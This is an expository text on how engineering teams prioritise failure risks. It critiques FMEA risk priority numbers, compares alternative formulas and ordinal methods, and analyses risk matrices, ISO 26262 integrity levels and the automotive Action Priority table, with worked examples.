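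*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) criticizes a draft cybersecurity standard for how it calculated risk. The draft, which failed its vote, combined ratings for likelihood and impact into a risk score, then divided the score by 4 to get a "risk reduction factor". If the levels were labeled with letters instead of numbers, the factor could be B × C / 4, which nobody could interpret.

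The second premise is the easiest to dispute. An engineer who rates one failure 8 and another 4 may well mean that the gap is large, and occurrence levels often stand for actual rates, which a new label would not change. But this argument supports using the rates themselves, not the ratings, which are not proportional to them. In AIAG's 2008 manual, a 7 stands for 1 failure in 100 and a 4 for 1 in 10,000. The first failure is 100 times as frequent, but its rating makes the product only 1.75 times as large.

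*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys which calculations give results that do not depend on the labels. If the inputs are separate ratio scales, such as a failure rate and a number of hours, the permitted continuous formulas are exactly the products of powers of the inputs. The military's criticality number is one of these. If the inputs share one ordinal scale, averages are ruled out but the median is allowed, and the main permitted formulas use only the minimum and maximum. The objection to the RPN is therefore specifically that it multiplies ranks.

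### 1,000 combinations, 120 values

Bowles (2005), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization*, lists four flaws in the method: it treats ranks as quantities, its scale has gaps, very different failures can have identical RPNs, and its sensitivity to small changes is uneven.

Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but their products take only 120 different values. The six highest are 1,000, 900, 810, 800, 729 and 720. The average over all 1,000 combinations is 166, and the median is 105. A company that acts only on RPNs above 100 ignores 499 of the 1,000 combinations, even though 100 is only a tenth of the maximum.

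Like 120, 60 and 72 can each arise in 24 ways. The statistician Wheeler (2011) examines 360 in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*. It seems moderate but is higher than the products of 862 of the 1,000 combinations. Fifteen combinations produce it, including a sudden safety hazard that affects about one vehicle in three and that design tests have a moderately high chance of catching (10 × 9 × 4), and an equally common flaw in fit and finish that design tests cannot catch (4 × 9 × 10).

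The effect of a one-point change also depends on the other two ratings. One more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN if occurrence and detection are both 8, as Ciani and colleagues note, but only 1 if both are 1.

Gaps in the RPN scale do no harm if the team only wants to rank failures. Taking the logarithm of the RPN compresses the scale to the range 0 to 3 and removes most of the gaps without changing the order of the failures. Ties are unavoidable because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce fewer distinct values. They are a more serious problem because failures with the same RPN can be very different.

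Uneven sensitivity matters more because it rewards the wrong improvements. On the 2008 occurrence scale, moving a cause from 4 to 3 makes it ten times rarer and cuts the RPN by 25%. Moving a cause from 2 to 1 eliminates one that was already down to one in a million and cuts the RPN by 50%.

Wheeler, the harshest critic, calls a product of three ranks "nonsense squared". Shorter scales don't stop different combinations from getting the same product. One of Wheeler's clients used four levels, numbered 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the 64 possible combinations gave only 16 distinct products.

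Wheeler also tells people who have chosen good projects with the RPN that their success did not come from it, but gives no evidence for this in the column. A bad method of combining ratings can still identify a failure that is bad in every respect. The last part of this section tests how often this happens.

### Multiplying real quantities

If the trouble is that the RPN multiplies ranks, one solution is to replace the ranks with quantities. Flaig (2015), in *Rethinking Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, proposes estimating the cost of a failure in dollars (C) and its probability (P), and calculating

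economic risk = C × P / (11 − D)

where D is still the detection rating from 1 to 10. Managers can compare the result with the cost of a fix, which they can't do with an RPN.

The detection rating remains a rank, however, and this distorts the result. Suppose a failure costs $1 million and has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the expected cost is $1,000. With the best detection rating, the formula divides this by 10 and gives $100. If the control actually lets through only 1 failure in 10,000, the expected cost is 10 cents. Using the share of failures that escape would fix this:

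expected loss = cost × probability × share that escapes

All three are ratio quantities, so their product is meaningful. The numbers can be hard to get, however. A factory can usually price scrap and rework, but a reader of Flaig's article doubted that dollars would work as well for injuries. Early in a design, a team may also not know the probability to within a factor of ten.

### Adding on logarithmic scales

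A team that can estimate only the order of magnitude can still rank failures by expected loss, if its scales are logarithmic. Suppose one step on any of the three scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor b. Then

loss = L₀ × b^S

probability = P₀ × b^O

share that escapes = E₀ × b^D

where L₀, P₀ and E₀ are constants that set where each scale starts. Multiplying the three gives

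expected loss = L₀ × P₀ × E₀ × b^(S+O+D)

The constants are the same for every failure, so the failure with the larger sum S + O + D has the larger expected loss. Adding the ratings amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent, just as a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths.

Multiplying the ratings can rank failures in the opposite order from adding them. Compare a failure rated 10, 1, 1 with one rated 4, 4, 1. The sums are 12 and 9, so with b = 10 the first failure has 10³, or 1,000, times the expected loss of the second. The RPNs are 10 and 16, so a team that multiplies would address the second failure first.

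In *Definition and Analysis of a New Risk Priority Number Concept*, Braband (2004) proposed an "Improved Risk Priority Number" that was based on a model of risk and as easy to use as the RPN. He illustrated it with a railway example. Ciani and colleagues trace the ARPN in IEC 60812:2018 to this work.

For the invented unit, the sums are:

- A, the brake that does not react to a pedestrian: 10 + 4 + 3 = 17
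- B, the lost parking image: 6 + 5 + 4 = 15
- C, the rattling chime: 3 + 5 + 8 = 16

Adding the ratings breaks the tie at 120 and puts the brake first, but it also puts the chime ahead of the parking image. Among failures with the same product, the sum is higher when the ratings are further apart. The four sets of ratings that multiply to 120 show this: 10, 6, 2 adds up to 18; 10, 4, 3 to 17; 8, 5, 3 to 16; and 6, 5, 4 to 15. The sum doesn't depend on which rating is high, so a deadly failure that is rare and fairly hard to catch (10, 2, 6) has the same sum as a trivial one that nobody can catch (2, 6, 10).

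### Where the sum breaks down

The derivation requires each one-point step to multiply the underlying quantity by the same factor on all three scales. Suppose instead that each step of occurrence multiplies the probability by 10, while each step of detection doubles the share of failures that escape detection. Of two equally severe failures, one is rated 5 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and the other 4 and 7. The second has the larger sum, but it is a tenth as likely to occur and four times as likely to escape detection, so its expected loss is 40% of the first one's.

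Weights can correct this. If the factors are b_S, b_O and b_D, the quantity to rank by is

S × log b_S + O × log b_O + D × log b_D

In the example, each step of occurrence has a weight of 1 and each step of detection a weight of 0.3 (the base-10 logarithm of 2). For occurrence and detection together, the first failure then scores 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 and the second 4 + 2.1 = 6.1, which puts them in the right order.

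Weights can't correct for steps of unequal size within one scale. On the 2008 occurrence scale, a cause rated 6 is 50 times rarer than one rated 10, but a cause rated 2 is 2,000 times rarer than one rated 6. A team with such a scale would have to replace the ratings with logarithms of the occurrence rates.

Some existing scales come close to the requirement. On Task Group 100's radiotherapy scales, the steps between ratings 2 and 8 average a little over a factor of 2 for both occurrence and detection. In MIL-STD-882E, the monetary loss thresholds rise tenfold from one severity category to the next. In ISO 26262, each exposure class above E2 covers about ten times the driving time of the one below, and the controllability classes change by a similar factor. Krisper describes the ISO 26262 method of combining severity, exposure and controllability as adding the ranks, and treats all three scales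 as logarithmic.

The car industry's severity scale is even further from having a constant factor between ratings. Krisper objects that it combines four kinds of effect: annoyance, loss of secondary functions, loss of primary functions and loss of safety. An 8 means a car that won't drive, a 9 means a breach of regulations, which may be a wrong date on a label, and a 10 can mean a death. No single factor describes both the step from 8 to 9 and the step from 9 to 10, so a team using this scale has no better mathematical grounds for adding the ratings than for multiplying them.

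Even on perfect logarithmic scales, a small difference between sums doesn't reliably show which failure is worse, because each rating covers a range. If every level spans a factor of 10, the three ratings together place a failure's expected loss only within a range spanning a factor of 1,000. Two failures with equal sums could therefore differ almost 1,000-fold, and only a gap of at least three points guarantees which is worse. The invented unit's sums of 17, 16 and 15 differ by at most two points, so they don't establish which of its failures is worst.

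### Weighted, exponential and fuzzy versions

Many researchers have tried to fix the RPN by changing its formula. Ciani and colleagues compared several of the alternatives on ten failure modes of a train's heating and air conditioning, using ratings from 1 to 10 by three reliability experts.

The exponential version (ERPN) adds powers of a base, usually 3:

ERPN = 3^S + 3^O + 3^D

The ERPN has 220 distinct values instead of the RPN's 120, and at most six combinations of ratings share a value. But it adds quantities that a model of expected loss would multiply, so the highest rating dominates the other two. A failure that is trivial, almost never happens and is impossible to catch (rated 1, 1, 10) has an ERPN of 59,055, higher than the 59,049 for a failure rated 9 on all three scales.

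Another version (URPN) multiplies occurrence and detection by a power of severity:

URPN = O × D × e^S

The proposers chose e (about 2.718) because it gives the most distinct values. The formula treats severity as logarithmic but still multiplies the other two ratings as ranks. In the train study, the three failures with the highest severity rating, 8, ranked highest.

These formulas aim to reduce ties, but fewer ties do not make an order correct. The ARPN does worst on ties, with only 28 values and up to 75 combinations sharing one of them. Three of the ten train failures tied at 21, so Ciani and colleagues judged its ranking meaningless. If the scales were logarithmic, though, the tie would be informative, because it would mean that the three failures have roughly similar expected losses.

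*Risk Priority Number* (2014), a set of Carnegie Mellon University slides that discusses weapon systems, offers the options of weighting each rating and of replacing the product with a weighted sum. In a product, doubling every severity rating doubles every RPN and leaves the order unchanged, so a weight has to be an exponent to affect the order, as in S² × O × D.

Fuzzy methods replace each number with overlapping verbal grades, so that a severity of 6 might be partly "moderate" and partly "high". They then apply rules such as "if severity is high and occurrence is low, then priority is moderate". A complete set may need hundreds of rules, and Ciani and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask an expert for that many. They also note that writing the rules brings back the subjectivity that the method was supposed to reduce.

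A badly chosen rule can do worse than the RPN. *Principles of Prioritization for Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Ngian, 2019) argues that a failure at least as bad as another on all three ratings should never rank below it. The RPN always meets this condition. Ngian reports that a published fuzzy analysis of a nuclear plant did not, because it scored a failure that could kill lower than one that could cause minor injuries, although the two had equal occurrence and detection ratings. The thesis gives two different fuzzy scores for the deadlier failure, 22 and 3, so the example should be checked against the original analysis, but any hand-written set of rules could produce this kind of error.

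### Methods that use only the order

A team can also accept that its ratings are ordinal and avoid arithmetic. Wheeler recommends rating each factor from 1 to 5 and writing the ratings as a three-digit code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. Each of the 125 combinations gets its own code, and the team works down from the highest.

When the invented unit's ratings are reduced to five levels, the codes are 522 for the brake, 332 for the parking image and 234 for the chime. The RPN calculated from the same ratings puts the chime first.

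Wheeler's code passes the relabelling test because it compares severity only with severity, occurrence only with occurrence and detection only with detection. The drawback is that later digits can never outweigh an earlier one. The team has to be willing to defend ranking a failure coded 511, which is deadly but extremely rare and almost certain to be caught, above one coded 455, which is nearly as severe, happens constantly and is undetectable.

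Franceschini and Galetto use only minimums and maximums. Their method gives each of the three scales an importance from 1 to 10 and calculates a risk priority code (RPC):

RPC = the smallest of max(11 − importance, rating) over the three scales

If a scale has low importance, 11 − importance is large, so the maximum is large whatever the rating. The scale therefore has little influence on the smallest value. When all three scales have an importance of 10, the RPC is the lowest of the three ratings. To break a tie for first place, the team counts how many of each failure's ratings are above the tied code.

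They applied it to four failures of a car's cooling fan, with four choices of importance.

| Failure | S, O, D | RPN | All equally important | S 10, O 8, D 6 | S 10, O 5, D 1 | S 1, O 5, D 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan vibrates | 5, 5, 4 | 100 | **4** | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Motor burns out | 5, 2, 5 | 50 | 2 | 3 | 5 | **5** |
| Motor crooked in its housing | 7, 2, 3 | 42 | 2 | 3 | **6** | 3 |
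| Motor mounted in the wrong position | 6, 6, 3 | 108 | 3 | **5** | 6 | 3 |

The bold figure marks the failure that ranks first after any tie-break. Each of the four failures ranks first once, so the result depends on how much importance the team chooses to give each rating. An RPN involves a similar choice, but the team doesn't have to state it.

The method also assumes, as Franceschini and Galetto state, that a given level means the same danger on every scale, so that a 5 for severity matches a 5 for detection. Without this assumption, the minimum of a severity rating and a detection rating has no meaning, and relabelling one scale could change the order.

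The table compares the methods on the invented unit. All use ratings from 1 to 10, and because 10 has two digits, the severity-first codes are written as three separate numbers instead of three digits.

| Method | A: brake | B: parking image | C: chime | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | 120 | 120 | 120 | Three-way tie |
| ARPN | 17 | 15 | 16 | A, C, B |
| ERPN | 59,157 | 1,053 | 6,831 | A, C, B |
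| URPN | 264,318 | 8,069 | 803 | A, B, C |
| Severity-first code | 10-4-3 | 6-5-4 | 3-5-8 | A, B, C |
| RPC, equal importance | 3 | 4 | 3 | B, then A and C |
| RPC, importance S 10, O 5, D 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | A, B, C |

Most of the methods put the brake first, but the purely ordinal method that gives the ratings equal importance puts the parking image first, because the image's lowest rating is higher than the lowest ratings of the other two. Following measurement theory does not guarantee a sensible order, because someone still has to decide how much a death matters compared with a missed inspection.

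### The product as a rough sorting aid

Defenders of the RPN answer that it was never meant to measure risk. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) describes it as a measure of priority rather than risk, which helps a team allocate limited resources. On this view, a team should work on a failure mode with an RPN of 900 before one with an RPN of 30.

That example is an easy one. An RPN of 900 requires two ratings of 10 and one of 9, so it is at least as bad on every scale as nearly any combination that gives 30. When one failure is at least as bad as another on all three ratings and worse on at least one, every sensible method ranks the first as worse, and relabelling the ratings can't change that order.

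Such clear cases make up about 33% of all possible pairs of the 1,000 combinations. In the other 67%, each failure is worse on at least one scale, so the order depends on how the team weighs the scales against one another. None of the six pairs in the cooling-fan table is a clear case, and neither is any pair in the invented worksheet.

Real worksheets may have more clear cases or fewer, because the ratings are not independent. Flaig points out that a severe scratch is easier to notice than a light one, which would produce fewer clear cases. *Probability Distribution of Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Mahmoudvand, Fiori Maccioni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical model of the RPN that allows for such dependence.

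The RPN is better for finding the worst failures than for showing that the others can be set aside. If any rating is 4 or lower, the product can't exceed 400. An RPN above 400 therefore means that all three ratings are at least 5, so a team that starts with these failures won't waste time on minor ones. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, 102 have an RPN above 400.

A low RPN guarantees much less. A failure rated 10 for severity, 10 for occurrence and 1 for detectability is deadly and constant, and only its controls keep it from reaching the customer. Its RPN is 100, so a company that acts only on RPNs above 100 would take no action on it. Only an RPN below 10 rules out a rating of 10.

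The train study is the best practical evidence for the RPN. Ciani and colleagues concluded that it ranked the failures most reasonably of all the formulas they tried, and every formula ranked the same failure, an electrical fault in the evaporator blower, as the most critical. But they judged what was reasonable themselves and did not compare the rankings with which parts later failed or what the failures cost, so the study shows only that the RPN can match expert opinion.

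Percentage changes in the RPN have less support than rankings. A 2026 white paper on proton therapy, *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, compares three ways of checking a patient's treatment, using expert ratings of 44 failure modes. Checks based on the machine's log files cut the total risk score by 40.3%, measurements by 34.7% and an independent dose calculation by 8.5%. The subcommittee warns that these percentages are not calibrated estimates of clinical risk, and an appendix discusses the weaknesses of the RPN, including its use of arithmetic on ordinal scales.

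Any such percentage depends on the numbers used to label the levels. If a new check lowers a detection rating from 8 to 4, the RPN falls by 50%. If the levels ran from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the same check would lower the rating from 7 to 3 and the RPN by 57%. On Task Group 100's scale, the share of failures that go undetected would fall from 15% to 1%, a cut of 93%. The wide gap between 34.7% and 8.5% would probably remain if the labels changed, but the narrower one between 40.3% and 34.7% might not.

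A reader of Wheeler's column described a compromise for customers who insist on RPNs. The reader's teams sort failures into three severity classes (9 and 10, 4 to 8, and 1 to 3), start with the most severe class, and use the RPN only to order failures within each class. Wheeler replied that sorting by severity is already the first step of the three-digit code. The compromise would put the invented brake first and the rattling chime last, and the RPN could misorder only failures of broadly similar severity. The car industry has gone further and replaced the RPN with Action Priority. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) tested how this change affects workload by simulating 10,000 combinations of ratings.

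## Matrices and action tables

A team can also skip the arithmetic and look up each failure's priority in a table. The simplest kind is the criticality matrix, or risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood in which each cell has a priority class. The car industry's Action Priority (AP) table adds detectability as a third rating. Whoever writes the table decides once, before the team rates anything, how a rare fatal failure ranks against a frequent minor one, and anyone can see that decision in the table.

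### Building a matrix

The first step in building a matrix is to choose levels for its two axes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives three options: words such as "remote", rough quantities such as a single death, or numerical ranges such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year.

The second step is to assign every cell to a class, either one at a time by judgment or with a formula. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army example that uses a formula. Likelihood runs from 1 to 5 and impact from 1 to 4, and the printed scores equal

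0.4 × likelihood + 0.6 × impact

Cells that score up to 2.2 are green, those from 2.4 to 2.8 yellow, those from 3.0 to 3.6 orange, and the rest red. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8 and a negligible event that is almost certain scores 2.6, so both are yellow. Wall objects that the Army gives no reasons for its numbers. Probability and outcome don't show how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, so in Wall's view the colours are meaningless unless the decision-maker sets them.

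The third step is to attach a decision to each class. According to the trade journal JPT, green in the oil industry usually means that the risk is acceptable, yellow means that the company should monitor the risk and reduce it if possible, and red means that the company must reduce it.

### The US military's matrix

The matrix in MIL-STD-882E combines the standard's severity categories with its probability levels. These are its cells, except those for eliminated hazards, as shown on a slide published by NDIA, a US defence industry association.

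| Probability | 1, Catastrophic | 2, Critical | 3, Marginal | 4, Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Analysts write each risk as a code made of its category and level. Suppose the invented unit's failure to brake for a pedestrian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone over the life of a car. Its code is 1D, which is in the Serious class. If the makers cut the chance to 1 in 2 million, the code becomes 1E, which is in the Medium class. A hazard that can kill stays at Medium or higher unless the makers eliminate it.

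A risk's class determines who may accept it. Under the 2015 acquisition rules quoted in a U.S. Air Force (2015) briefing, the program manager can accept Medium and Low risks, but a Serious risk must be accepted by an official at program executive officer level, and a High risk by the service or agency's acquisition executive. A representative of the system's users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, according to the extract from the standard in AcqNotes' *element 7 accept risk and document*.

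This arrangement gives a program manager a reason to argue a risk down from Serious to Medium, because a Medium risk needs neither a senior signature nor the users' agreement. The standard limits one way of doing this, which is to change the definitions or the matrix. As quoted in a U.S. Air Force (2014) briefing, it requires a program to use the published versions unless it gets formal approval for an alternative, which must be derived from the published tables. The current text is Change 1 of September 2023, listed as the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

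### The integrity levels in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 combines its classes for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3) in one table. Each combination gives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM", which means that the company's ordinary quality management is enough. The table leaves out S0, E0 and C0 because an event in any of these classes needs no ASIL. The number before each result below is the sum of the three class numbers.

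| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1 | 3: QM | 4: QM | 5: QM |
| S1, E2 | 4: QM | 5: QM | 6: QM |
| S1, E3 | 5: QM | 6: QM | 7: A |
| S1, E4 | 6: QM | 7: A | 8: B |
| S2, E1 | 4: QM | 5: QM | 6: QM |
| S2, E2 | 5: QM | 6: QM | 7: A |
| S2, E3 | 6: QM | 7: A | 8: B |
| S2, E4 | 7: A | 8: B | 9: C |
| S3, E1 | 5: QM | 6: QM | 7: A |
| S3, E2 | 6: QM | 7: A | 8: B |
| S3, E3 | 7: A | 8: B | 9: C |
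| S3, E4 | 8: B | 9: C | 10: D |

Krisper points out that the sum determines every entry in the table. A sum of 6 or less gives QM, 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Of the 36 combinations, 18 are QM, 8 are A, 6 are B, 3 are C and 1 is D.

Multiplying the ratings would not reproduce the table. S2, E2 and C3 multiply to 12, as do S1, E4 and C3, but the first combination is rated A and the second B. Adding the ratings suits these scales because they are roughly logarithmic.

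Under the sum rule, changing one input by one class moves the result by at most one level. Larger disagreements can move it further. For example, reversing a car can be rated E4 or E2, depending on how the team measures exposure. If a frozen parking image were rated S3 and C2, E4 would give a sum of 9 and ASIL C, while E2 would give a sum of 7 and ASIL A.

Each level determines how rigorously the company must develop the electronics. According to Krisper, the strictest requirements are so hard to meet with a single component that companies split the work between redundant subsystems with lower levels. The subsystems must be independent, so that one cause can't disable them all.

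### Conditions for a consistent matrix

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, worked out what a matrix must look like if its classes are to agree with a calculated risk. The argument in Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, applies to matrices whose sides stand for numerical scales. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the proof step by step. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. Cox sets three conditions:

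- **Weak consistency:** every risk in the top class is larger than every risk in the bottom class.
- **Betweenness:** if probability and severity both rise gradually, a risk can't go from the bottom class to the top class without passing through a class in between.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get the same class, at least at the top and bottom of the scale.

The third condition can't hold for every class. Points of equal risk form a downward-sloping curve, because a higher severity needs a lower probability to give the same product. Cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so the curves cut through the cells.

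Weak consistency alone means that a High cell can't share an edge with a Low cell. Suppose both cells cover probabilities from 0.5 to 0.75, with severities of 0.25 to 0.5 in the Low cell and 0.5 to 0.75 in the High cell. A risk in the Low cell with probability 0.74 and severity 0.49 comes to 0.36, which is larger than the 0.26 for a risk in the High cell with probability and severity both at 0.51.

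A High cell also cannot appear in the lowest row or the leftmost column, because those cells include probabilities or severities close to zero and so contain risks smaller than some in the Low class. A matrix that meets the condition therefore needs at least three classes.

With all three conditions, the lowest row and the leftmost column must be entirely Low, and the row and column next to them can't contain High. For a three-class matrix with three or four equal levels on each side, only one pattern is left. Krisper reports two possible patterns for five levels. This is the one for four:

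| Probability | Severity 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 0.5–0.75 | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 0.25–0.5 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 0–0.25 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The conditions prevent the worst errors, because no Low risk is above 0.25 and no High risk is below it. Other errors remain possible because Medium overlaps with both. A risk with probability 0.24 and severity 0.98 has a product of 0.235 and is rated Low, while one with probability 0.26 and severity 0.26 has a product of 0.068 and is rated Medium.

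Many matrices in use fail even the weaker test. JPT reports that most of the oil-industry papers in a review used matrices with inconsistent colours, in which some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

The military matrix does better, at least for monetary losses. With the standard's dollar thresholds and the example probabilities in its appendix, the smallest High risk is a $10 million loss with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is an expected loss of $10,000. The largest Low risk is a loss of just under $100,000 with a probability of 1 in 100, which is an expected loss of just under $1,000, so the High and Low ranges don't overlap. The matrix's pattern of classes differs from Cox's, but Cox's pattern applies to equal steps, and most of the military levels are ten times as wide as the ones below them.

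The classes in between do overlap in expected loss. A $10 million loss with a probability of 2 in a million is Serious, with an expected loss of $20. A $90,000 loss with a probability of 1 in 2 is Medium, with an expected loss of $45,000. A program may have good reasons other than expected loss to worry more about the rare disaster.

Krisper repeats a similar example that Cox and colleagues worked out for an earlier edition, MIL-STD-882C. One system spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both spills count as frequent. The small spills are rated Medium because their severity is negligible, while the large spill is at least marginal and is rated High. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. The 2012 matrix still puts the large spill in a higher class, because a frequent marginal hazard is Serious and a frequent negligible one is Medium.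 The error comes from rating each spill separately, and rating the weekly total would avoid it.

### Poor resolution and reversed rankings

A matrix can't order two risks in the same class, and it orders risks in neighbouring classes unreliably. On the four-level matrix above, 7 of the 16 cells are Low and 4 are High. If risks were spread evenly over the grid, about 22% of randomly chosen pairs would have one Low and one High risk (2 × 7/16 × 4/16), and these are the only pairs the matrix is certain to order correctly. For typical matrices, Cox puts the share of pairs that can be compared correctly and unambiguously at less than 10%.

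The results get worse when severe events tend to be rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and the matrix has two levels on each axis, divided at 0.5. The cell where both levels are low is rated Low, the cell where both are high is rated High, and the other two are rated Medium.

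| Severity | Frequency | Risk | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every Medium risk on this line is smaller than every Low risk, so a team that worked on the Medium risks first would always address the smaller risks first. Choosing at random would be better, which is why Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless" in these cases. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the pattern to be common, because safety work concentrates on making the worst events rare.

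They tested the problem on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. More severe infections were rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between severity and frequency. The matrix placed the infections in only two classes, Medium and Low, and still ranked those classes correctly. The two Medium infections, cytomegalovirus and Epstein-Barr virus, had calculated risks of 40 and 90, and no Low infection had a risk above 3. But risks within the Low class covered a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3.

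The researchers found a reversal only when they added four invented infections, taken from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated Medium, but their calculated risks, 0.21 and 0.5, were lower than that of a real infection rated Low. The test was weak because no real infection reached the top two of the four classes. The calculated risks also depend on the researchers' severity judgments, such as that HIV is 10,000 times as severe as the TT virus.

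### The case for matrices

Krisper concludes that people should avoid risk matrices altogether and work with quantities. Vatanpour and colleagues disagree, even though they confirmed Cox's concern. They think building a matrix can start a useful discussion about what can go wrong and how well an organization has prepared for it, but that the result should only inform the decision.

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, also values the discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and directs decision-makers to the most important risks. In a reply to the critics, he accepts most of their findings but says they study the matrix in isolation from the information people put into it. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't show how people use the drug.

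This defence is fair for a matrix that a team draws on a whiteboard and then argues about. It is weaker for the military's matrix, where the class determines whose signature a program needs and nobody has to discuss whether a particular Medium risk is larger than a particular Serious one.

The evidence on whether matrices communicate risk well is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Matrices were not always better than plain text, although labels that increased geometrically helped people understand them in some designs.

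Another response is to define the classes so that people can check them against events. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) does this for forecasts such as heavy rain in Sydney. Its scoring method adds a contribution from each column of the matrix except the leftmost, and forecasters score best by following the matrix honestly. The paper rejects the product of certainty and severity as a measure of risk because that product is inconsistent with this use of a matrix, a point it traces to Cox. The method needs a record of forecasts and outcomes, which a team designing a new product rarely has.

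### The Action Priority table

*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, warns that matrices get cumbersome with more than two inputs. The AIAG-VDA handbook's AP table has three inputs and runs over several pages. Barsalou condensed it into a single grid. In the version below, the four letters in each cell are the classes (High, Medium or Low) for detection ratings of 1, 2 to 4, 5 to 6, and 7 to 10, in that order.

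| Occurrence | S 1 | S 2–3 | S 4–6 | S 7–8 | S 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | L L L L | L L M M | M M H H | H H H H | H H H H |
| 6–7 | L L L L | L L L L | L M M M | H H H H | H H H H |
| 4–5 | L L L L | L L L L | L L L M | M M M H | M H H H |
| 2–3 | L L L L | L L L L | L L L L | L L M M | L L M H |
| 1 | L L L L | L L L L | L L L L | L L L L | L L L L |

The three failures of the invented driver-assistance unit, which all have an RPN of 120, get these classes:

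- A, the brake that does not react to a pedestrian (10, 4, 3): the last column, the row for occurrence 4–5 and the second letter give High.
- B, the lost parking image (6, 5, 4): the column for severity 4–6, the same row and the second letter give Low.
- C, the rattling chime (3, 5, 8): the column for severity 2–3, the same row and the fourth letter give Low.

The table separates the lethal failure from the other two, which the RPN could not do. It also puts a failure rated 10, 10, 1 in the High class, although its RPN is only 100. A failure that is at least as bad as another on all three ratings never gets a lower class.

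Small changes in the ratings can still have large effects. Suppose the team revises failure A from 10, 4, 3 to 10, 3, 4, because the software has had more testing but the track test is less familiar than the team thought. The RPN stays at 120 and the sum of the ratings stays at 17, but the class falls from High to Low, skipping Medium. Cox's betweenness condition is meant to prevent this kind of jump, and the sum rule in ISO 26262 does prevent it.

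Severity has the greatest influence on the class, so disputes about severity matter most. If a team rates the loss of the parking image 9 instead of 6 because the law requires the image, the failure's class rises from Low to High.

The handbook's boundaries also changed before publication. In the extract from the draft table in VDA QMC's 2018 presentation, severities 5 to 8 formed one band, and failure B was Medium. The draft's separate table for monitoring while driving was stricter about danger to people. It gave High for severity 10, frequency 3 and monitoring 4, whereas the published table for designs gives Low for the same three numbers. Frequency and monitoring are different scales from occurrence and detection, so the numbers describe different situations, but a reader moving between the two kinds of worksheet could easily confuse them.

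### What the classes require

For High, the team must either find an action that improves prevention or detection, or document why the existing controls are adequate. For Medium, it should do one or the other. For Low, it may act but need not. A company can therefore leave a High item unchanged if it documents a convincing reason.

According to VDA QMC's presentation, the classes rank the need for action, not the size of the risk. A lethal failure with an occurrence rating of 1 is Low because the design has already made its cause impossible, leaving nothing to prevent. A Low rating therefore doesn't mean that the failure is harmless, and the number of Low ratings a company has doesn't measure how safe its cars are.

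The distinction is less convincing for failure A, rated 10, 3, 4. Its cause is rare but possible, and the test could miss that cause. Management might not see it either, because the draft handbook recommended a management review that left out Low failures. A company could close this gap by having managers review every failure rated 10 for severity, whatever its class.

According to Barsalou, SAE's J1739 standard lets teams choose between AP and the RPN. Teams should state on the worksheet which one they use, since a customer who expects an RPN threshold of 100 may not accept a list of items rated High.

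### Counting the classes

The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings divide as follows in Barsalou's version of the table.

| Severity | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 152 | 12 | 36 | 200 |
| 7–8 | 116 | 48 | 36 | 200 |
| 4–6 | 54 | 114 | 132 | 300 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 36 | 164 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 322 | 210 | 468 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 200 combinations for the most severe failures are Medium, so a small change to failure A could take it straight from High to Low.

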